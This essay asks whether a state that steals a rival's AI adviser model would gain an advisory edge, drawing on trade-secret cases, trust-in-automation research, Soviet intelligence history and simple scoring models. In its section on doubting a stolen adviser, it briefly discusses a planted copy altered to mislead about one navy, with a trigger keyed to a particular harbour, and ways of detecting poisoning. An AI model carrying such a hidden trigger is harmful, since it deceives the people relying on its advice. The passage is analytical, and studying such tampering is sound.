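In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts on 20 August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months for his offences.

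MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A sentence of under a year may not deter an engineer who expects to become rich. But Ding was caught, lost his career at Google and could have faced a much longer sentence if the espionage counts had stood.

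Ding's files would help a state that wants to train its own models, but not one that only wants to run a stolen adviser. This is also only one case, and it was discovered. An engineer who copied nothing but used what they remembered in a new job would leave far less evidence.

A rival can also question a defector or a prisoner, but it may not know what to ask. Collins found that laser builders who didn't want to help competitors answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. A visitor who didn't know that the length of a wire mattered would not ask about it. An analyst under interrogation could also volunteer nothing, and might not realise which of her habits were important. A rival would therefore learn more from someone who worked willingly alongside its staff for a year than from a week of questioning.

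A state that already has capable analysts would often do better to train them than to acquire trained staff from elsewhere. They know its leaders, records and language, and need only learn to work with AI, which they can start doing at once on an open-weight model. A small state with few analysts is in a much weaker position, because a stolen model would not supply people who know when its answers don't fit the situation.

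### Could the model teach its own users?

If a stolen model can explain how best to use it, criticise a draft briefing and warn of its own common errors, the rival can also use it to train staff. The need for the know-how described above might then be much less of an obstacle than it was for bombs or lasers, since a diagram of a laser could not answer questions about why the laser had failed.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support staff who worked by online chat at one company. The company gave some of them an AI tool that suggested replies and was trained on past conversations, including what its best staff did differently. Those with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Novices improved most, while the most skilled staff gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Staff with two months'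 experience and the tool did as well as staff with more than six months' experience without it. When the software failed and the suggestions stopped, people who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned from using it.

This is good evidence that AI can spread tacit knowledge, even though the tool dated from 2020 and 2021, long before current models. Nobody had to write down what made the best staff good, because the AI picked up patterns from their conversations. But customer support produces thousands of similar cases with quick results, whereas a government faces few naval blockades. A model can also learn only from the parts of an analyst's work that were recorded, and she may have kept her doubts about the spring exercise to herself.

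A modern model might have solved Collins's laser problem by listing the long wire among the likely faults, because the physics is well known. It would probably do worse with local knowledge, such as whether a certain admiral's silence means he agrees. Beginners may also be unable to tell when the model is wrong. If it misreads naval exercises, the whole staff could learn its error by asking it how to read them.

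The customer-support study also suggests a danger for the owner. Suppose the prime minister's government records every correction its analysts make to the model's estimates and fine-tunes the model on them. After a few years, the model may have learned to discount the spring exercise without being told to. New analysts would learn faster, and the government would depend less on the veteran who has followed the navy for 15 years. But the model's weights would then contain some of her judgement, and a thief could copy them in one night.

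## Can a leader's well-founded trust in an AI adviser be copied?

A rival cannot steal a leader's trust in an AI adviser, but it can copy or recreate much of the evidence that supports that trust. Learning from real decisions how far to trust an adviser would take years. Anyone who has the model can instead test it on hundreds of past questions within days, although the results will overstate the model's ability if its training data included the answers. The owner may also have altered the model before the theft in ways that ordinary tests might not reveal. Even so, the owner's experience with the model probably gives it only a modest advantage, because people are often poor at judging when to follow an AI, and what they learn goes out of date when the model or the government changes.

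### Trust that matches reliability

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people work with automatic machinery. It defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could come to harm. Trust is calibrated, as in the port example, when it matches what the machine can do, so high trust is right only for a highly reliable machine. Trusting a machine more than it deserves is called *overtrust*, and trusting it less is called *distrust*.

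Trusting automation too much or too little has caused accidents or waste. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

In war, either error can kill people. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute them partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. The opposite happened in 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification,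 according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

The harm from each error depends on the question. Suppose the prime minister's AI adviser is right 90 percent of the time about ship movements but only 50 percent of the time about the neighbour's intentions, while her staff are right 60 percent of the time about both. The table shows how many questions she would get right out of 100, 50 of each kind.

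| How she uses the adviser | Ship movements | Intentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Always follows it | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Follows it only on ship movements | 45 | 30 | 75 |

Lee and See call it *specificity* when trust distinguishes between a machine's functions in this way. A neighbouring state that stole the model and knew only that the leader relied on it heavily would get 70 right instead of 75.

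*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter standard, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong in each case. By that standard, the prime minister still over-relies on the adviser on the five ship questions it gets wrong. To catch those errors, she would need to know something about the particular question, such as that clouds covered half of the satellite photograph.

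### Seven years of results

Suppose the prime minister knows that her staff are right on 60 percent of yes-or-no questions. Her new AI adviser would be right on 70 percent in the long run, but she doesn't know this yet. In the first year, it answers 20 questions, and she learns the outcomes. It will get 14 right on average, but an adviser no better than her staff would get 14 or more right a quarter of the time by luck. A score of 14 would therefore be only weak evidence that the adviser is better than her staff.

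A statistician would set two conditions before declaring the adviser better. The risk of doing so when it is only as good as the staff should be at most 5 percent (a one-sided 5 percent test). The chance of recognising an adviser that really is right 70 percent of the time should be 80 percent (the test's *power*). The number of cases she needs is then approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]² ≈ 142

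The square roots measure how much the results vary by chance at each level of accuracy. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent conditions. She would call the adviser better if it got at least 95 of the 142 questions right. At 20 questions a year, the test would take about seven years.

The wait depends mainly on how much better the adviser is.

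| Adviser's true accuracy | Cases needed to tell it from 60 percent | Time at 20 cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 65 percent | 583 | 29 years |
| 70 percent | 142 | 7 years |
| 80 percent | 33 | Under 2 years |

The leader might therefore be able to confirm a superhuman adviser's advantage fairly quickly, but might never be able to confirm a slight one. These figures could be too low, because they treat all questions alike. To measure the adviser's accuracy on ships and on intentions separately, she would need 142 cases of each. If she also had to measure her staff's accuracy on a separate set of questions, she would need about 280 for each adviser. But scoring probabilities could shorten the wait, because a forecast of 90 percent carries more information than a plain yes.

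A rival can't earn trust this way with a stolen model, because a copy of a publicly sold model would probably lose its lead over free models within months.

### Testing the model on past questions

Instead of waiting for new events, the rival could test the model on several hundred old questions in an afternoon. The main difficulty, as when analysts practise on past crises, is *leakage*: the training data may already contain the answers. Suppose the model gets 60 percent of new questions right but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the old ones. It will get all of that quarter right and 60 percent of the rest, for a score of 70 percent. The rival would then mistake an adviser no better than the prime minister's staff for one that is clearly better.

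To avoid this, the rival could use only questions settled after the model's training data ends, and block its search tool from finding later articles. Forecasting websites supply hundreds of such questions, and one study mentioned earlier used 464. But few questions will have been settled since the newest models' training data ended, so the test is weakest just after the theft of a new model, when the copy is most valuable.

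A state's secret archive could provide a better test. If the neighbour's foreign ministry kept records of private negotiations whose outcomes never became public, no model could have learned those outcomes in training. The ministry could give the model what its diplomats knew at the start of each negotiation and compare the model's predictions with the results. This is an inference. The ministry would need many cases with clear outcomes, but an old and well-organised bureaucracy might have them.

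Experts can judge some kinds of advice without waiting for an outcome. In a US Air Force experiment that compared AI tools with human planners, the humans took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force considered 48 percent of them viable and tactically valid (Breaking Defense, 2026). John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said his team saw no hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He cautioned that the comparison had many caveats, and planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests made subtle errors. A rival could run a similar test to see whether a stolen model can plan a convoy, but the test would not show whether the model can tell when a foreign president is bluffing.

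The owner can run all these tests too, so they do not put the rival ahead. But they substitute for much of the experience that only the owner would otherwise have.

### What people do with an AI's advice

A test helps only if people use its results. Horowitz and Kahn studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a simple military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or enemy. In most rounds, a supposed team member then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

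When the adviser was an AI, participants with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. But the adviser was right only about half the time, and changing an answer was sometimes correct. The percentages are therefore a better measure of willingness to take advice than of misplaced trust.

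In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. The totals behind these percentages seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3 percent of rounds and the civilians in 18.2 percent.

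The cadets also considered whether the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when it had been tested extensively and 4.6 percent when it had not. For the civilians, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They scored 77 percent in practice rounds, while the civilians scored 52 percent, about what guessing would achieve, and so had little reason to keep their own answers. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after adjusting for practice scores, but the surveys took place three years apart, and many more people had used AI by the second.

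Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected right advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably overstates how stubborn both groups were. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what we would expect if it covered all their easier rounds with an AI adviser, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

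Identifying aircraft is a small task, and results from 22-year-old cadets may not apply to heads of government. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) offers broader evidence, combining 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

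The result depended on who was stronger. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
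| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems the study covered, so people who were worse than the AI often overruled it when it was right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but studies of generative AI show a similar pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better where people and the AI handled different parts of the task. The agents may have misread some papers, and people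 checked only 30 papers at each stage. Few if any of the experiments concerned strategic decisions, which may be harder or easier to share with an AI.

If the pattern holds for governments, a state that steals an adviser much better than its own officials will lose part of the gain by overruling it at the wrong times. The owner's officials will probably do the same, so the owner's advantage in trust may be small. The rival might also catch up with a crude rule, which is to always follow the adviser. People judging the hotel reviews would have got 73 percent right instead of 69 if they had always followed the AI. A leader with a very good adviser might also do better this way than by judging case by case, at least where no single mistake would be disastrous.

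Leaders may find it hard to trust an AI that makes decisions itself. In two simulations with military and policy professionals, Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University compared a crisis without AI, one with AI as a support tool and one in which AI could make decisions. According to the VCU Wilder School, the professionals hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge. When it was a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. Whyte concluded that having seen a technology before does not remove these doubts, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

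### Reasons to doubt a stolen adviser

Lee and See describe three kinds of information that support trust in a machine: how well it performs, how it works and what its makers intended it to do. A thief can test a stolen model's performance and inspect its weights, though nobody can fully interpret those billions of numbers. But the thief knows that the makers did not intend the model to help it, and they may have altered the copy it stole.

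Suppose the neighbour has stolen an adviser that is right 70 percent of the time, while its own staff are right 60 percent of the time. It suspects that the prime minister's government planted the copy and trained it to give wrong answers about her navy. If the neighbour puts the chance of this at 20 percent, the adviser's expected accuracy on questions about her navy is 0.8 × 70, or 56 percent, which is below the staff's. The neighbour would do better to ignore the adviser on those questions whenever it puts the chance above one in seven. The prime minister's government would gain from this doubt even if it had not tampered with the adviser.

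If the model is on public sale, the neighbour could check its copy by asking it and the commercial version the same questions. This would probably expose a clumsy alteration, but might miss one that took effect only when a question mentioned a particular harbour. The neighbour can't make this comparison if the owner keeps the model secret. It could still use the copy for tasks where its staff can check the answers, such as planning a convoy, and ignore it on questions about the owner.

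Planting an altered model would also be awkward for the owner, which would have to put the copy where thieves would find it but the owner's staff would not use it. No government is publicly known to have done this. The closest evidence is the laboratory work described earlier, in which researchers tampered with a model so that it later revealed its users' training data.

American intelligence specialists at a 2026 meeting worried that officials would trust the confident output of their own AI systems even if an adversary had poisoned it, according to *AI+Intelligence Summit*, a summary by the Washington policy group SCSP. They suggested using small models trained on vetted data to detect such manipulation before it reached policymakers. A thief with vetted data on the right subjects could use the same method to check a stolen model.

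### Good spies whom Moscow didn't believe

The Soviet Union twice obtained excellent secret information and refused to believe it. In the first half of 1941, Soviet intelligence had several sources reporting that Germany planned to invade. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with friends in the German embassy, warned of an attack, as did a source in the German air force's headquarters. On 17 June Stalin wrote on a report from the air force source that the man was a "disinformer", and added an obscenity. Germany invaded five days later.

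Stalin had some grounds for doubt. Earlier warnings had given dates in May that passed without an attack, and Germany was spreading false explanations for the troops on the border. Britain warned him too, but it would have benefited from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. However, he had also made it dangerous for his officials to contradict him. The head of military intelligence passed on reports of a coming invasion but commented that they were probably British or even German disinformation.

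The second case involved five Britons who became Soviet agents after studying at Cambridge, including Kim Philby, an officer in Britain's foreign intelligence service. During the war they sent Moscow so many British secrets that their controllers grew suspicious. According to Philby's reports, Britain had hardly any agents in the Soviet Union, which Soviet intelligence thought impossible. In October 1943 Moscow told its officers in London that the five were double agents and sent a team to follow them, but it kept collecting their documents. Moscow changed its mind in the summer of 1944, after other sources had confirmed much of Philby's material.

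In both cases, Moscow held accurate reports against the source because they contradicted what it already believed. The same could happen to a stolen AI adviser. If it estimated that the neighbour's navy could keep up a blockade for only three weeks, the admirals might call this proof that the prime minister's government had tampered with the adviser. They would then distrust it most on the questions where they most needed its help.

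A stolen model is easier to check than a spy, because its new owner can question it thousands of times and compare its answers with known facts. Moscow needed months to check Philby's documents against other sources. A suspicious government could check a stolen model within days, except on subjects where it has no independent information. But better checks would not help a leader who ignores the results. Stalin had several sources reporting much the same thing and still rejected them.

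### Borrowing the owner's confidence

A rival's leaders might trust a model because they saw it work for its owner. Lee and See include reputation and gossip among the influences on trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes people who trust AI "by proxy", after watching others use it.

In the US Army War College's trial, the AI adviser's developer, William Barry, at first kept it hidden behind a laptop screen and consulted it while taking part in a seminar. Some of the other students said his advantage was unfair. In the third lesson they demanded to see it, according to War Room, and one of them, a helicopter pilot, later described being sceptical at first. The students had watched Barry use the adviser in the same room for several lessons.

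Another government would see much less. Suppose the prime minister moves her minesweepers two days before the blockade because an agent told her the date. The neighbour may conclude that her AI adviser is excellent, and her government might publicly credit the AI to protect the agent. The neighbour would also hear more about the adviser's successes than its failures, so it could copy her level of trust without learning which questions the adviser handles badly.

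Lushenko's own experiment gives a little evidence about how rivals' choices affect trust. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about an imaginary war in which the Army used a new AI technology. Each officer rated nine versions that differed in features such as accuracy, human control, casualties and which other countries had the technology. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise version and 0.59 for the least precise. He expected officers to trust the technology more if adversaries such as China used it too, but he does not report this expectation as confirmed. However, an adversary can use a technology without visibly succeeding with it, and most of the features concerned weapons and operations more than advice.

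A rival could learn more by stealing the owner's record of the adviser's past advice and what happened afterwards. If the prime minister's staff had logged 142 cases over seven years, the rival could copy them all in a night. It would learn, for example, that she was right to discount the adviser's views on intentions. The record would be a less reliable guide to how the adviser would handle the rival's own questions, and it would describe a system that included her intelligence feeds. The rival would also have to believe that nobody had falsified the log, but it could check some entries against events it knew about.

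### When the owner's trust runs out

The state that owns the system can also lose this trust, because a prime minister who loses an election takes her experience of the adviser with her. Her successor might serve four years, see 80 resolved cases, and still have only slightly better than an even chance of recognising that the adviser is right 70 percent of the time rather than 60. He may also distrust it just because she relied on it.

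A new version of the model causes a similar problem. If the government changes models every year, no version will build up more than about 20 resolved cases. The log still shows how the government uses such tools, but the new model may be better than the old one on questions about intentions and worse on questions about ships.

An adviser's long success can also make its users careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people followed wrong automated advice more often when the system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After five years of good ship counts, the prime minister's staff might stop checking them, while a suspicious neighbour using a stolen copy of the adviser would check every one.

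Since neither side can collect enough cases for each version, both would have to rely on other people's tests. Horowitz and Kahn distinguish trust, which comes from personal experience, from confidence, which can come from benchmarks and the people who run them. A leader can have confidence in an adviser she has never used if she believes the officials who tested it. The prime minister's government could keep a testing office that examined every new model and stayed in place after elections. The neighbour could set up its own office and practise on open-weight models before stealing anything. It would then need weeks rather than years to decide how far to rely on a stolen model, if its president accepted unwelcome results.

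## Would an advisory edge rest mainly on the model or on what surrounds it?

As long as companies sell the best models to almost anyone, an advisory edge would rest mainly on the data, software, staff, procedures and trust around the model, because a rival can already get a model nearly as good as the owner's. If a state had a secret model far ahead of anything on sale, most of its edge could come from the model, and a major power that stole it could close most of the gap. A small state would gain less from the same theft. These are inferences, since no state is publicly known to have stolen another's AI adviser and used it.

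### The case for the model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this case in *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. He argued that however much a country spends building it, the finished product is a file, and a rival that steals the file gets the result of all that spending at once. He compared this to Nazi Germany getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made in Los Alamos. The comparison to finished bombs rather than bomb designs is fair because stolen weights can be run as they are.

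He did not think this was true of every model. In his view, stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China without the methods used to make it. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. The thief could use it to build a better model, so would not be left with an outdated one, and the American lead would vanish. He also believed a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive at that stage.

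American officials have made milder claims. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, accused foreign entities of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. A day earlier, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill against model theft. RAND warned that stolen algorithmic insights could save an adversary years of AI progress. These claims all concern who has the best AI. They don't show that a government with a copy of it would make equally good decisions, which is the point in dispute.

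Aschenbrenner also predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead of open-weight models once they stopped publishing their methods, unless the methods leaked. But by mid-2026 the publicly visible lag was only about four to seven months. He could reply that the methods did leak, and distillation probably helped keep the gap small. But Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, told a congressional hearing that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have made innovations of their own. If so, a lead in models is hard to keep even without theft.

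Aschenbrenner's comparison with trading firms supports his case better. People in that business told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage. This is plausible because the competitor already has traders, market data and connections to the exchanges, and lacks only the idea. A stolen model would be just as valuable to a state that already had the rest of the advisory system.

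### The case for the surroundings

The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why inventors often lose out to imitators. One of his examples is the British company EMI, which brought the first CT scanner to market in the early 1970s. Hospitals needed training and repairs for such a complicated machine. General Electric had a network to provide them, which was a complement to the scanner. EMI had no such network and left the business within a decade. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a later version of the argument, lists customers and suppliers as well as imitators among those who often gain most from an invention.

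Teece's theory predicts that when an invention is easy to copy, the profits may go to whoever owns the complements. Stolen weights are very easy to copy, and no patent will stop a foreign intelligence service from using them. But the theory doesn't imply that the model's owner is safe. In Teece's CT scanner example, General Electric was the imitator. Similarly, a rival with better intelligence and staff could get more out of the model than its owner does.

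Teece also thought complements matter less before an industry settles on a standard design, because nobody yet knows which complements the winning product will need. AI advisers may still be at that stage, since workflows written for one model may not suit the next.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies similar economics to war. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter. In the same way, it argues, AI makes prediction (filling in missing information) cheaper, so the good data and clear judgement (deciding what matters and how much) that go with it become more valuable.

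In the port example, the prime minister's decision depends on both the chance of a blockade and how much she should fear provoking the neighbour, and a forecast can't settle the second. Suppose she puts the harm of sending minesweepers at 10 units, counting fuel and the risk of provocation, and the harm they would prevent in a blockade at 50 units. She should send them if the chance of a blockade is above 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percent, so a 30 percent estimate is a reason to act. If she fears provocation more and puts the harm of sending them at 20 units, the threshold rises to 40 percent, and the same estimate is a reason to wait.

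An earlier paper by the same pair, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgement is easy to define in advance. Machines have the advantage in logistics, which has plentiful data and easily defined judgements. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but judgements that are hard to define, so people and machines should work together. Strategy and command have sparse data and judgements that are hard to define, so people have the advantage. Strategic advice falls into the last two groups.

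This part of the argument is weaker now. It dates from before ChatGPT, when AI's best-known successes were in tasks such as recognising images and playing Go. Models have since matched the best human forecasters on some tests, including on questions with little data to learn from. The point about judgement has held up better, but it doesn't clearly favour the owner of a model. The neighbour's president has his own priorities and doesn't need to steal hers. Judgement gives her an edge only if she and her staff are better at it than he and his staff are.

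Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that a state needs both money and organisational capacity to adopt a military innovation. Acquiring an aircraft carrier, for example, did not mean a navy could fight with it effectively. According to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he found that most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, cost an enormous amount but required little reorganisation, and even a crude one was extremely powerful.

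A stolen adviser is cheap to acquire but harder to organise around, so its organisational demands are more like those of an aircraft carrier than a bomb. Unlike a crude bomb, a crude adviser isn't very powerful, because its advice has to be better than what leaders would have thought of anyway. A rival might also counter the adviser instead of copying it. For example, the neighbour could shrink the prime minister's edge by holding exercises every month, so that no pattern of ship movements pointed to a blockade. Goldfarb and Lindsay similarly expect an adversary whose moves AI can predict to change the problem.

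The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a broader claim about whole economies. According to the Elliott School, his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* investigates why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies at scale, rather than who invented them. In a South China Morning Post interview excerpted in *China vs. USA* (2026), he gave the example of electricity. The Soviet Union was a leading innovator in the field, but by 1970 the United States had spread electricity most widely. Even the American productivity gains came only four decades after the first dynamo, because they depended on other inventions such as steam turbines.

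Ding's evidence is a poor guide to how long a state would take to adopt an AI adviser, because electricity had to reach millions of factories and homes, while an adviser has to reach a cabinet and perhaps a few thousand officials. He may still be right about which skills matter, but it is hard to say which country has more of them. Asia Policy (2025) quotes his view that the United States is better placed than China to develop the skills AI requires, and notes that he calls such forecasts speculative. Chan told Congress that Chinese companies are putting adoption first. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* cites Stanford figures that rank the United States 24th in AI adoption, at 28 percent, against 61 percent in Singapore. These figures cover civilian use and may have little to do with how well a cabinet uses advice.

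The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world gradually because organisations are slow to change. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that later effects may not be gradual even if early ones are. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the later effects will be fast. Narayanan doesn't rule out powerful advisers. According to the forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer*, he has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. His disagreement with Aschenbrenner seems to be more about speed and control than about whether such systems will exist.

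Several sources argued again in 2026 that the edge rests mainly on what surrounds the model. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* argued that the Pentagon has historically failed at adoption, not invention. The Cipher Brief called a lead of a few months in models "effectively meaningless" for armed forces that take years to absorb AI. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the same outlet that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to those who deploy them faster and have better access to operational data. Estes now works for a security company that might gain from this view, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority.

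### What the Maven figures suggest

The best available numbers on the combined effect of a model and its surroundings come from Maven. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses images from American satellites. According to the official, computer vision, an older kind of AI that recognises objects in pictures, raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The number rose to 5,000 after Palantir added Claude and simplified operators' work.

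Adding Claude was therefore associated with a fivefold gain, but in a system that already processed 1,000 targets a day. A rival still handling fewer than 100 would probably not have reached 5,000 by adding Claude, because Claude worked on the output of the rest of the system. Some of the gain may also have come from the simpler workflow, which was introduced at the same time.

The figures also measure quantity, not quality. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, notes that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran without achieving strategic success.

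### A worked illustration

Nobody has measured the real values, so the scores here are invented to show how much the answer depends on how the parts combine. State A's model and surroundings both rate 4. State B's model rates 1 and its surroundings rate 2. B then steals A's model, which raises B's model score to 4 and leaves A's scores unchanged.

One simple rule is that the quality of advice is

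quality = model^a × surroundings^(1 − a)

where a, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the model counts. If a is 0.5, quality is the square root of the model's score times the surroundings' score. A's advice then rates √(4 × 4) = 4, and B's rates √(1 × 2) = 1.41, a gap of 2.59. The theft raises B to √(4 × 2) = 2.83. B has gained 1.41 and closed about 55 percent of the gap.

If a is 0.2, doubling the surroundings' score raises quality by 74 percent, while doubling the model's raises it by only 15 percent. Under a different rule, the weaker part sets the limit, so a system with a model of 4 and surroundings of 2 gives advice of quality 2. The last column of the table shows what would happen if B could somehow copy A's surroundings instead but had to keep its own model.

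| How the parts combine | B before | B after stealing the model | Gap closed by the model | Gap closed by the surroundings instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model counts for more (a = 0.8) | 1.15 | 3.48 | 82% | 6% |
| Both count equally (a = 0.5) | 1.41 | 2.83 | 55% | 23% |
| Surroundings count for more (a = 0.2) | 1.74 | 2.30 | 25% | 57% |
| The weaker part sets the limit | 1 | 2 | 33% | 0% |

A's advice rates 4 in every row, so the same theft closes between a quarter and four fifths of the gap, depending on the rule. When both parts count equally, acquiring A's model closes more of the gap than acquiring its surroundings would, but only because B started further behind in models. If B's model had rated 2 and its surroundings 1, the two percentages would be reversed.

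In the bottom row, B's surroundings limit it to 2, so a model rated 2 would help it as much as a model rated 4. B could download a mediocre model instead of stealing a better one. This rule fits some questions well, such as where a fleet is when there are no data on it. It fits other questions badly, because a strong model can partly make up for thin data by using them better. An adviser that handles many kinds of question probably follows several of these rules at once.

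### What rivals can get without stealing

The scores above assume that B had nothing better than a model rated 1. If B had already downloaded an open-weight model rated 3.5, and both parts counted equally, its advice would rate 2.65 before the theft and 2.83 after it. The theft would close only 13 percent of the gap, most of which comes from the surroundings. This case is closer to the position in 2026, when the best public models were only months ahead of free ones.

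Governments can try to widen that gap by restricting access. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both worldwide. Within days the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the best, according to the Washington Examiner's *America's AI edge is trust. China is betting we'll squander it* (2026). The US government later reversed its decision. Marks (2026), in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems*, concludes that such capabilities are unlikely to stay with a single company or country. He is a retired American general who was arguing for open-weight models, so he had a reason to stress how quickly others catch up. The episode supports his conclusion for models that companies sell.

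It is weak evidence about a model that a state keeps to itself. Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it doesn't release, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest. The same is true of any government that works closely with AI companies. If a government had a model rated 4 while the best on sale was rated 1, the first set of scores would apply, and the model would again be the part most worth stealing.

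### Reasoning or secrets

How much a model matters varies with the question as well as the state. In the formula, a would be high for questions that depend on public evidence, such as whether a coalition will survive the year, and low for those that depend on a secret, such as the date of a blockade.

Suppose A's leaders face 100 questions a year. For 90 of them a is 0.8, and for the other 10, which depend on a secret, it is 0.2. If all the questions are equally important, B closes about 77 percent of the total gap by stealing the model. If each question that depends on a secret is ten times as important as each of the others, B closes about 55 percent. The model still accounts for most of the gap in both cases, mainly because B's original model was so poor, but its share falls as the questions that depend on a secret become more important.

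### What the rival already has

The same stolen model would help some thieves much more than others. In the next table, A is unchanged and every rival has a model rated 1 before the theft, but the rivals' surroundings differ.

| Rival | Surroundings | Gap closed if both parts count equally | Gap closed if the weaker part sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with few analysts and sensors | 1 | 33% | 0% |
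| Middling state | 2 | 55% | 33% |
| Major power | 3.5 | 88% | 83% |
| Power with better surroundings than the owner | 5 | All of it, and the rival overtakes | 100% |

A major power has satellites, embassies, spies, a large trained staff and computers to run the model. It may lack only the model, like the competitor in Aschenbrenner's example of the trading firm. The bottom row is the danger described in Teece's theory, where the imitator gets more out of the invention than the inventor. An owner that is ahead of a major power mainly in models has good reason to fear theft, provided the stolen model is also far better than those on sale.

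A small state has the least to gain from using a stolen model itself, but the table assumes that it works alone. It could offer the model to a major power in exchange for intelligence reports, which would give each state a part it lacked. It could also ask an ally for access to the ally's adviser instead of stealing a model. Horowitz found that many states able to build nuclear weapons made a similar choice: they sided with the United States instead of building them and accepted the obligations of an alliance. The small state would have to trust, though, that its ally wasn't shaping the advice to serve the ally's own interests.

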